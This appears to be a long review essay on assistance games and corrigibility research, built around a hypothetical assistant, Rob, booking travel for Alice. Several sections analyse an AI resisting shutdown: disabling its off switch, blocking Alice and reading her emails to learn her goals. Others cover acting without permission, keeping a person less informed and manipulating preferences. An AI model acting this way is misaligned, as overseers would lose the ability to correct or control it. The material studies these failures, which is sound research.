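The Heaven or Hell problem shows why lasting damage makes it hard to learn by trial. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it can learn only by trying, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most earlier guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it periodically. Others cover only how well the agent acts after a mistake. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there would earn more.

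Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows their own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every round.

Like the earlier algorithm, their agent asks the mentor when the mentor has not yet chosen the proposed action in a nearby state, and otherwise follows an ordinary learning algorithm. The distance that counts as nearby has to balance safety against the number of queries, and it shrinks as the horizon grows.

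The proof has three steps. First, an algorithm designed to learn the correct action after every round still works if it learns the action only in randomly chosen rounds, though it makes more mistakes. Second, adding the rule about unfamiliar states makes such an algorithm avoid catastrophe. Third, an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns almost as much reward as the mentor, without being changed.

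The third step is surprising, because an agent can usually stay safe by doing very little. The step works because the safety guarantee holds for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation, so "catastrophe" can mean any permanent move away from where the mentor would have gone. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's regret into how much worse its actions are than the mentor's in the states it reaches, and how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. Their sum is at most $T+1$ times the total added risk. For states on a line, the added risk falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so the lost reward grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

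This guarantee differs from the one in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, where a bad round doesn't affect the preferences or options in later rounds. The assistant in that model can learn by trial, but an assistant that might end up in Hell needs someone to ask.

### Useful work before the answer comes

The mentor in these models answers immediately, but often the person isn't available yet, and the agent has to decide what it can safely do in the meantime. The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave an example on the podcast TalkRL while discussing *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Pedro Freire, Neel Alex and colleagues. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't talk to it. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes it, waits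 for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie.

The robot can't turn the crust back into flour, but the crust will be useful whichever of the three possible answers Alice gives. An action is safe to take before the answer arrives if the agent can easily reverse it or if it is right under every answer the agent considers possible. The second condition depends on the agent having considered enough possibilities. If Alice might not want a pie at all, making the crust could be a waste.

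Shah contrasts this robot with a system in which one part learns what Alice wants and a separate part then acts on the result. Only the first part can ask questions, and it can't make a crust while it waits for an answer, so the system has to guess the filling or put off all the work until Alice comes home. Shah says that alternating between the parts doesn't solve this problem, because they still don't plan together. In an assistance game, one agent plans both the baking and the question, and it can make later steps depend on an answer it hasn't heard yet.

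An agent that plans its questions and actions together can also put off a question until it becomes relevant to what the agent might do. A system that tried to learn everything about Alice's preferences before acting might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed. Her answers would reveal something about her objective, but the system would probably never use them.

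Shah notes that these results describe optimal agents, not a practical way to build them. The agent has to track how probable each of Alice's possible reward functions is and update every probability as she acts, which soon becomes impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise say that researchers had studied assistance games only in simple settings partly because planning under uncertainty is hard.

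### Keeping options open

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that can't ask at all. In their *delayed-specification assistance game*, the person reveals the whole reward function at a random time $t$. The agent learns nothing about it before then and can't influence when the answer comes. Until then, the best policy maximises

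$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right] ,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions and $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. POWER measures how well the agent could do from a state, on average, once it knew which reward function was the true one. The first term favours actions that look good on average now, and the second favours states from which the agent can still pursue many different objectives.

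Whether to commit now or wait depends on how soon the answer is likely to come. Suppose Rob has to rent an office for Alice, who needs to be in one of two districts but hasn't said which. Rob thinks they are equally likely. A permanent lease is worth 10 per month in the right district and 0 in the wrong one, so its average value is 5 per month. A temporary office is worth 4 per month, and Rob can leave it at any time. Each month counts for 90% as much as the one before.

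If Rob signs a lease now, the expected total is 50. If it rents the temporary office, it gives up 1 per month on average but can choose the right district once Alice answers. The two plans are equally good when Alice has a 1 in 45 chance of answering each month. Rob should keep the temporary office if an answer is more likely than that, and otherwise sign a lease. If Alice will never answer, only the average reward matters, as in the result of Ramachandran and Amir.

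Turner and colleagues show that when the chance of an answer is the same at every step, the agent can find its best policy by solving an ordinary Markov decision process. This is much easier than solving an assistance game in general. The simplification depends on the person revealing everything at once and on the agent not having to plan questions.

The researchers tested the idea in two small grid environments. In one, an agent moving toward a goal could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner. In the other, it could bump into a person. They compared an agent that pursued only the stated goal with one that was also penalized for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated goals. Each agent received the true objective at step 10. The researchers scored it on its reward up to then and on the best it could do afterward.

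| True objective | Crate environment | Person environment |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without the side effect | Cautious agent ahead by 472 | Cautious agent ahead by 495 |
| The exact opposite | Cautious agent behind by 2 | Cautious agent behind by 20 |
| 1,000 random objectives | Cautious agent ahead in 78% | Cautious agent ahead in 49% |

Caution therefore helped much more under the intended objective than it hurt under the opposite one. Across random objectives, it usually helped in the crate environment but made little difference in the other, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why. Part of the reason could be that a permanently stuck crate makes many objectives impossible to achieve, while bumping into someone may rule out few.

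Keeping options open can also be dangerous. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that shares an environment with people might stop them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. Their model rules this out by assuming that nothing the agent does affects when the answer arrives. A designer who wants an agent to preserve options therefore has to make sure those options include the person's ability to intervene.

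### How good does the mentor have to be?

The guarantees for agents that ask for help are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, their chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is about 37%, and an agent with no regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

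In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Kosoy in which an agent eventually earns the best possible reward as long as its mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The result assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment. It suggests that a cautious but mediocre mentor can be more useful than a brilliant one that occasionally causes a disaster.

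The mentor must also be available whenever the agent needs help. A self-driving car that meets something unfamiliar may be able to stop at the side of the road, but a surgical robot may not be able to stop halfway through an operation. The models of Plaut and colleagues don't give the agent a safe action to fall back on. Some earlier work assumes that the agent knows a fully safe policy from the start. The agent could follow that policy while the mentor is away, but someone would have to establish that it is safe.

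### Can the agent recognise the unfamiliar?

Asking in unfamiliar states works only if the agent notices that they are unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Suppose an agent meets 100 unfamiliar states, and guessing in any one of them carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. If its detector catches 90% of them, the agent guesses in the other ten and has about a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The detector has to catch 99% to raise that chance to 95%.

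Two states can also look similar when the difference between them matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably about the same for both, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a representation that placed the two spots far apart.

The model also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. Suppose Alice used to like early flights but now has a baby, which Rob's records don't show. Her next trip looks like all the others, so Rob books an early flight without asking.

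Even with perfect detection, the agent may have to ask for a very long time. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the share of rounds with queries falls as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 1% after about 100 million rounds with one dimension, but only after about $10^{44}$ with ten, because the number of queries needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent existing data at the start could greatly reduce the number of queries.

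They also suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone does after serious food poisoning. Rob could book a slightly earlier flight than usual before it risks booking the first flight of the day. If Alice minds a small change a little and a large one a lot, Rob would learn of the danger from her reaction while she was still willing to use Rob. Such a trial is safe only if the damage grows gradually, which Rob would have to know beforehand.

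## Does an uncertain agent still defer when answers are costly or unreliable?

A person can stop an agent from doing lasting damage only if the agent lets them. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the objective if someone switches it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the off-switch game to find out whether an agent that is unsure of the objective would behave differently.

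The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the person's control, for example by disabling the off switch. The action is worth $U$ to the person, but the robot doesn't know $U$. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Rob's choice between booking the hotel, doing nothing and proposing the booking is an instance of this game.

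The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\} ,$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. A rational person allows the action whenever $U$ is at least 0, and the incentive becomes

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\} .$$

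The first term is the gain from the actions the person would allow, and the second is the loss from those they would refuse. Neither can be negative, so deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This is the value-of-information theorem applied to a single yes-or-no answer. In the original hotel case, the two terms are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8.

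The result requires the person's decision to be linked to $U$. Suppose Rob believed Alice would approve 60% of bookings whether she wanted them or not. Proposing the hotel would then have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking it immediately would have an expected value of 10, so Rob would do better not to ask. More generally, deferring to a random decision is worth some fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can't exceed the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. A robot that models use of its off switch as a random event therefore has no reason to leave the switch working.

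### Adding a price

The game assumes that asking is free. If a question has a price $c$, the robot should defer only if Δ is greater than $c$. Suppose Rob's belief about the value of a booking follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - |\mu|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. With a mean of 10, the incentive falls quickly as Rob becomes more certain.

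| Standard deviation | Chance that Alice would refuse | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.04 |

At a price of 1 per question, Rob should ask only in the first case. In the second, it should book without asking, although there is a 16% chance Alice would refuse. The bookings she would refuse lose about 5 on average, so asking would save only about 0.8 per booking, which is less than the price of the question.

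These figures are for a single booking. In the second case, if one answer from Alice settled two identical bookings, it would be worth 1.67, and Rob should ask. But if she had to approve each booking separately, the total value of her answers and the total penalty for asking would both double, and Rob should still book without asking.

A designer could try to strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first receives a noisy estimate of $U$. This excess uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because it was worse at picking which one to propose.

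A designer could also leave the burden of answering out of Rob's calculation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recommend something similar in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where they say that a person who values the off switch should not penalise communication with the robot. Rob would then ask whenever Δ was above 0, but the burden on Alice would be the same. In the third case, a question with a true burden of 1 would gain her only 0.04, so she would lose overall. She might accept that loss to keep control, but her reason for valuing control would not be in the game's reward function.

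### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it.

To study less extreme cases, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The person allows an action worth $U$ with probability

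$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}} ,$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. For a normal belief, they show that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C) ,$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which the probability of approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if those decisions had nothing to do with $U$. The first is the benefit from the person's decisions depending on $U$, which is larger when the robot is less certain.

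With these assumptions, deferring is better than not deferring exactly when

$$\sigma^2 > 2\,|\mu|\,\beta .$$

To see why, suppose the mean is positive and compare a booking worth $u$ with one worth $-u$. The bad booking is only $e^{-2\mu u/\sigma^2}$ times as likely as the good one, but Alice is $e^{u/\beta}$ times as likely to refuse it. A correct refusal saves as much as a mistaken one loses, so refusals help on balance if the product of these two factors exceeds 1, which happens when $1/\beta$ is greater than $2\mu/\sigma^2$.

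If questions are free and the robot's estimate of a booking's value has a mean of 10, the highest β at which it should defer to Alice is 20 when the standard deviation is 20, 5 when it is 10, and 1.25 when it is 5. At those limits, Alice would wrongly refuse a booking worth 10 about 38%, 12% and 0.03% of the time. A very uncertain robot should therefore defer even to someone who is often wrong, but once it is fairly confident, it should defer only to someone who almost never makes a mistake that large.

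Neth considers errors that don't depend on the stakes. With probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. In the original hotel case, where the value is between −40 and 60, Rob should defer if

$$c < 8 - 26\,\varepsilon .$$

In Neth's second case, the value is between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and the condition becomes

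$$c < 0.5 - 41\,\varepsilon .$$

If questions are free, Rob should defer in the first case unless more than about 31% of answers are wrong. In the second case, booking without asking is better once about 1.2% of answers are wrong, or if a question costs 0.5, even when every answer is correct.

The type of error matters as well as the rate. In the second case, suppose Alice answers at random when the booking is worth between −5 and 5 to her and is always right otherwise. Her answers are then wrong 5% of the time, four times Neth's limit, but the errors lose only 0.125 on average, and deferring is still better by 0.375. Neth's limit is low because it assumes that Alice is as likely to refuse a booking worth 80 as one worth 1. Mishearing could cause errors that are equally likely whatever the booking is worth, but indecision probably wouldn't.

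### Robots that learn from people's choices

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with a belief about $U$ that the researchers specify. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot form its belief from the person's choices between pairs of options. The person sometimes chooses the worse option when the two are close in value. The robot then either proposes a new option to the person, puts it into effect without asking, or keeps what the person already has.

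If a robot is certain what a person wants and the person makes mistakes, deferring is provably never the robot's best choice. If the robot is uncertain and the person is rational, deferring is always best. If the robot is uncertain and the person makes mistakes, the best choice depends on how uncertain the robot is and how error-prone the person is. When communication also carries a penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it expects to learn nothing.

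The researchers tested this in 1,000 simulations, giving the robot 30 noisy choices each time. One robot used a single best estimate of the person's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three others used different approximations of the full probability distribution. All three sometimes deferred, and their decisions differed little. Even a rough measure of uncertainty therefore restored some deference.

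The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar problem on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. A simple learning algorithm finds the reward function that best explains a user's behaviour and then acts to maximise it. This can work if the agent finishes learning before it acts. It can go badly if the agent is still learning while it acts, because it maximises its best guess when it should ask the user about whatever it is unsure of.

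A person can also look less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time. A robot that assumes people can always rank their options will treat this inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer. Letting the person answer "I can't compare these" would avoid that mistake.

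### Deferring and learning

Neth's second hotel case seems to conflict with the theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40, so Rob would do worse by asking even if asking were free.

This is because a deferring agent has to follow the answer, and at this error rate Rob would do better to book even after Alice says no. Her refusal lowers the probability that she wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%, but the hotel is worth 45 on average if she wants it and only −5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would book either way, and asking would be worth exactly 40. The theorem still holds, but it shows only that Rob has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's answer, not that Rob will follow it.

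One response is that Rob is right to overrule Alice. If its beliefs are accurate, most of the value it protects is real. Neth accepts this but points out that it depends on Rob's prior, its beliefs before asking. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 when the true range is −40 to 60, and 2% of Alice's answers are wrong. Rob books without asking, which is worth 10 to Alice on average, while deferring would have been worth about 17.5. The off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down what people want. If answers can be wrong, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard.

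The consequences are more serious if Rob's action is irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which an AI system could stop climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange. If the system is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks their answer might be misleading, it will go ahead without asking.

### Agents that avoid free information

So far Rob has maximised expected utility. Neth also considers agents that follow other decision rules. Some of these agents would refuse free information, even if they could use it however they liked.

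One such rule, risk-weighted expected utility, gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In this example, the function is the square of the probability. Suppose a booking is worth 10 if Alice likes it and −10 if she doesn't, both equally likely, and her answers are right 80% of the time. After a yes, the probability that she likes it is 80%, and Rob values the booking at

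$$-10 + 0.8^2 \times 20 = 2.8 ,$$

so it would book. Before asking, however, Rob expects to gain 10 with probability 0.4, lose 10 with probability 0.1, and otherwise get 0. It values this at

$$-10 + 0.9^2 \times 10 + 0.4^2 \times 10 = -0.3 .$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob would rather not ask. It knows it would book after a yes, and it gives a lot of weight to the chance that the yes is wrong. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value the same answer at 3. Here, avoiding information leads Rob to do nothing, which is less worrying than acting without permission. But designers who want agents to be careful about worst cases might choose this kind of rule and lose the guarantee that the agent will want to ask.

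Neth says that agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also avoid information. An agent might also doubt that it will process an answer correctly. Exact updating by conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent can only approximate it. In the second hotel case, suppose Alice's answers are always right, but Rob thinks there is a 2% chance that it will record the opposite of her answer and act on the mistake. Hearing the answer is then worth about 39.7, and Rob would rather book without hearing it.

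Neth argues that assumptions strong enough to prove that AI systems will defer may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions don't guarantee deference. Neth also argues that we shouldn't assume misleading answers are rare, but doesn't estimate how often they would change what an agent does, so the argument doesn't show that failures to defer would be common.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

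Alice may also make a bad decision because she doesn't know something that Rob does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), using a version of the off-switch game in which each player sees only part of the situation. In this version, Alice is rational and Rob can ask her questions without penalty.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely.

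| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. They refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, so the average result is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code and approves only on version 2.0.

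The assistant sometimes acts without permission in this plan, even though it wants exactly what the person wants and the person makes no mistakes. A penalty for each question would increase the plan's advantage, because the plan requires half as many questions. The plan is better than never asking as long as the penalty is below 2.5.

If the assistant could also tell the person which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, at least one best plan has it always defer. But in one example, giving the assistant just one extra message changes the best plan from always deferring to almost never deferring.

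Giving the person more information can also reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the code is either type A or type B, and the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always ask, and the average result is 1. If the person sees the full version number, the average result is about 1.17 when the assistant always asks, and about 1.33 when it runs type A without asking and asks only about type B. Because the assistant doesn't ask about type A, the person can infer type B from a question, and this is more useful when they see the full version number.

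Similar results hold when the person doesn't infer anything from being asked. In that case, giving the person more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant could have a reason to keep them less informed. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such situations occur in practice. In the model, the person benefits when the assistant acts without asking, so acting without asking is a problem only if the model's payoffs leave out something the person cares about.

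### More than one round

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) tested how much the off-switch result depends on assuming that there is only one round, that the person is rational, and that asking questions carries no penalty.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to switch off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes the second action. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off". A person who then says "switch off" is also telling the robot that none of its other actions is worth waiting for.

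With many rounds, the robot could ask the person to approve a whole plan at once, but people make more mistakes when they judge long plans. Asking about one small step at a time reduces the mistakes but requires more questions. In Neth's second hotel case, for example, if the error rate is 1%, a question is worth asking only if it reduces utility by less than 0.09. If Rob asks before every step of a 100-step plan, he asks 100 questions, and Alice may find even that loss per question too high.

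Freedman and Gleave don't think an agent should ask constantly. A household robot that checked before picking up each mug would be useless. They note that the agents in their examples usually fail fairly safely, by waiting or looking for more information, and are unlikely to take an action the person has just refused. They suggest measuring corrigibility on a scale. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure, provided it judges its own uncertainty accurately.

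### Fully updated deference

An agent may stop deferring once it has learned enough in other ways, even if questions are free and answers are reliable. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out this argument, which is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the possibility in their paper. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

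Suppose Rob is planning a year of travel for Alice. It thinks she wants the plan to be either cheap, fast or low in emissions, and starts to make a cheap one. Alice reaches for the off switch, so Rob concludes that she wants one of the other two, and that both are equally likely. A compromise between them would be worth 40. Guessing would be worth 90 if Rob was right and 0 if it was wrong, or 45 on average. If Rob lets Alice switch it off, she will make her own plan, worth 60. Switching off is the best of these options, even though Rob could make a better plan than Alice if it knew what she wanted.

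But Rob could also stop Alice from pressing the switch, read her old emails until it knows which kind of plan she wants, and then make a plan worth 90. Even if the delay loses 10, the plan is still worth 80, so Rob keeps itself running. Rob still uses Alice as a source of evidence, but she no longer has the final say. Because Rob can foresee all this, it has a reason to resist before it has learned anything.

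Making the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by observing people wouldn't keep it deferring, as Arbital explains. The agent defers because it believes that people will do what is right under the true objective, and if they do, it can learn the objective from their actions. If nothing could ever resolve its uncertainty, it would act on the average of the possible objectives, as in Ramachandran and Amir's result, and have no reason to defer.

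*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* reaches the related conclusion that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn about the objective, regardless of how uncertain it currently is. The post also cites a theorem that this expected information gain shrinks toward zero fairly quickly as the agent acts.

If each question has a cost, the agent stops asking before it has learned everything. Suppose Rob's belief about the hotel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, and each observation is as uncertain as this starting belief. If the mean stays the same, the standard deviation falls to 10 after three observations and to 5 after fifteen. If asking costs 1, Rob should ask at the start but not after the third observation, even though there is still a 16% chance that Alice would refuse.

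### Is this a problem?

The argument is part of a long disagreement between MIRI and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov replied that it mostly concerns a mistaken prior. In Arbital's example, none of the agent's hypotheses matches what people want. If the agent's hypotheses include the true objective and it reasons correctly, it resists being switched off only when staying on is better for people. In the travel example, Alice gets a plan worth 80 instead of 60. An agent could still misjudge whether staying on is better, but more capable agents should make fewer such mistakes.

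This works only if better reasoning can correct the mistake. If Rob gives the true objective a probability of zero, no evidence will raise it. Suppose Alice wants to spend the year near her sister, which isn't one of Rob's three hypotheses. Rob will still become confident in one of them, and her attempts to stop it will only change which one it chooses. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more extreme example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is.

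An agent can also have the wrong model of how people behave. In Gleave's example, an AI is so convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream that when they ask for chocolate, it decides they are too embarrassed to admit what they really like. MIRI's *New paper: "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework"* summarises Ryan Carey's description of four situations in which agents in assistance games fail to be corrigible. An agent has a reason to follow a shutdown instruction if it can learn from it something about which actions are valuable, but this reason can disappear if the agent's model is wrong.

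Vendrov concedes that it may be impossible in practice to build an agent whose prior includes the true objective, and that training may reward agents more for getting things done than for having accurate beliefs. He claims only that these are the real difficulties and that talking about deference obscures them.

Christiano thinks the argument from fully updated deference is good for a narrower purpose. Many researchers expect never to find a method that learns exactly what people want, so they hope for agents that will accept correction even after learning the wrong thing. The argument shows that uncertainty about the objective can't provide this, because the uncertainty eventually runs out. Christiano concedes that this may take a long time, and that uncertainty could be useful until then. He also concedes that an agent might learn that people want it to accept correction. And he thinks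 uncertainty about whether people would mind being killed is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, since the evidence makes it so obvious that they would.

Rohin Shah doesn't think an agent's refusal to be switched off is a problem in itself. If a toddler in a tantrum wished their parents were dead, the parents wouldn't help the toddler by dying. He also expects a well-designed agent to go on learning for a very long time. An agent with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them learning one fact about the objective if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the future. That uses only a millionth of the available time, so almost any question would be worth the delay.

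Shah's defence also depends on the agent having the right set of possible objectives and the right model of how people's behaviour reflects them, and he says nobody knows how to specify either. Small errors might lead to disaster, and they are harder to correct if the agent can't be switched off. All three agree with Arbital that an agent with an accurate enough prior wouldn't need to defer. They disagree about how close designers can get to such a prior, and whether uncertainty would keep an agent open to correction long enough to find the errors.

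Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games is instead that deep learning may not produce a system to which the theorems about deference apply. Developers choose how to train a system but don't write the resulting program, and many different programs could fit the training examples equally well. The theorems apply only to programs that track their uncertainty about what people want and ask when it matters, and training might produce one that doesn't.

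## What if people do not know what they want, or the learning changes it?

In an assistance game, the person knows the objective from the start. But if Alice has never taken the first flight of the day, she can only guess whether she would like it. Suppose her guess is no better than Rob's, she will make ten trips, and Rob can't read her reactions. Each question reduces the total value by 1. As before, the probability that she will like early flights is 0.7, and each one is worth 10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't.

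If Rob asks before the first trip, it learns nothing, because Alice does not know whether she likes early flights until she has taken one. Rob then books early flights throughout and expects a total of 9. Asking is worthwhile only after her first early flight, and if Rob books one and then asks, it expects 1 + 9 × 7 − 1 = 63. If Alice had already known her taste, Rob could have asked first and expected 69.

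### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues designed their assistive bandit problem for people in Alice's position. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, and the robot picks either that option or a different one. The person sees how much reward the robot's choice earned, but the robot sees only what the person asked for.

If the person already knew the best option and asked for it more often than any other, the robot could pick the most requested option. Its expected regret would then stay below a fixed limit, however many rounds they played. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, so it is easier to help someone who knows what they want than to find the best option from scratch.

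The same rule can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose Alice knows that her usual hotel gives her a good night 60% of the time. A new hotel would give her one 80% of the time, but she doesn't know that. She always asks for the hotel with the best record so far. There is a 20% chance that her first night at the new hotel is bad, in which case its record is 0% and she never asks for it again. If Rob just follows her requests, they lose an average of 0.2 good nights per trip from then on.

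Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can prevent this if the person asks most often for the option with the best average record. The robot tries every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise picks whatever the person has requested most. If Rob books the new hotel on trips 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, Alice will stay there 100 times in 10,000 trips, which is enough to correct an unlucky first night but only 1% of her trips. Rob can't see how those nights went, but Alice learns from them, and Rob learns from what she asks for next.

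The researchers also trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds. In any round, each of the four options earned either 1 or nothing. The table shows how much the robots' help added to the total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model of the person | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
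| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimism with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five did worse than they did alone when paired with a robot that assumed they already knew the best option. Such a robot treats a person's experiments as mistakes and overrides them, so the person doesn't find out how those experiments would have turned out.

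Someone who chooses poorly alone can be easier to help than someone who chooses well. A person who switches after every failure does poorly alone because they leave even the best option whenever it fails. But if they ask for the same option again, the robot can infer that it succeeded. The robot can therefore learn as much from their requests as if it saw the rewards itself, and Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can do as well as the best possible player. In the simulations, this person's regret with help was 3.5, close to the best player's 3.2 without help.

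Thompson sampling includes random choices, so each request reveals less about what the person has learned. Across 12 strategies, people whose first five requests carried more information about the best option had lower regret with help (correlation −0.82). The small loss for the Gittins player comes from imperfect training, since an ideal robot would have copied that player's requests.

In another version, the robot either picked an option itself or let the person pick, so it had to give up a turn to learn what the person thought. The trained robot first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched the person choose, and finally stuck with the option that seemed best. It skipped the first stage when the person already knew the best option. When the person is still learning, it can be better for the robot to try the options before letting them choose.

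In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan later called the need to model people's learning the paper's main result. The paper had described it as surprising that a better learner may be harder to help, but Chan now considers this fairly obvious. He also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and notes that the paper doesn't show how to use the idea in practical algorithms. All the people in the experiments were simulated, and a robot with the wrong model of how they learned could make them worse off. For example, a robot trained to help someone who switches options after failures lowered the reward by 0.60 when it was paired with someone who chose the option with the best record.

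### When a trial produces its own approval

In the assistive bandit, experience reveals a taste that the person had all along, but experience can also create a new one. In a discussion of *Reward function learning*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that questions can do this too. When an AI asks people about their preferences, both the AI and the people learn about them, and the people also form new ones. Armstrong thinks people need to form new preferences because their existing ones are incomplete and contradictory. But forming them through an AI's questions also gives the AI a way to manipulate people.

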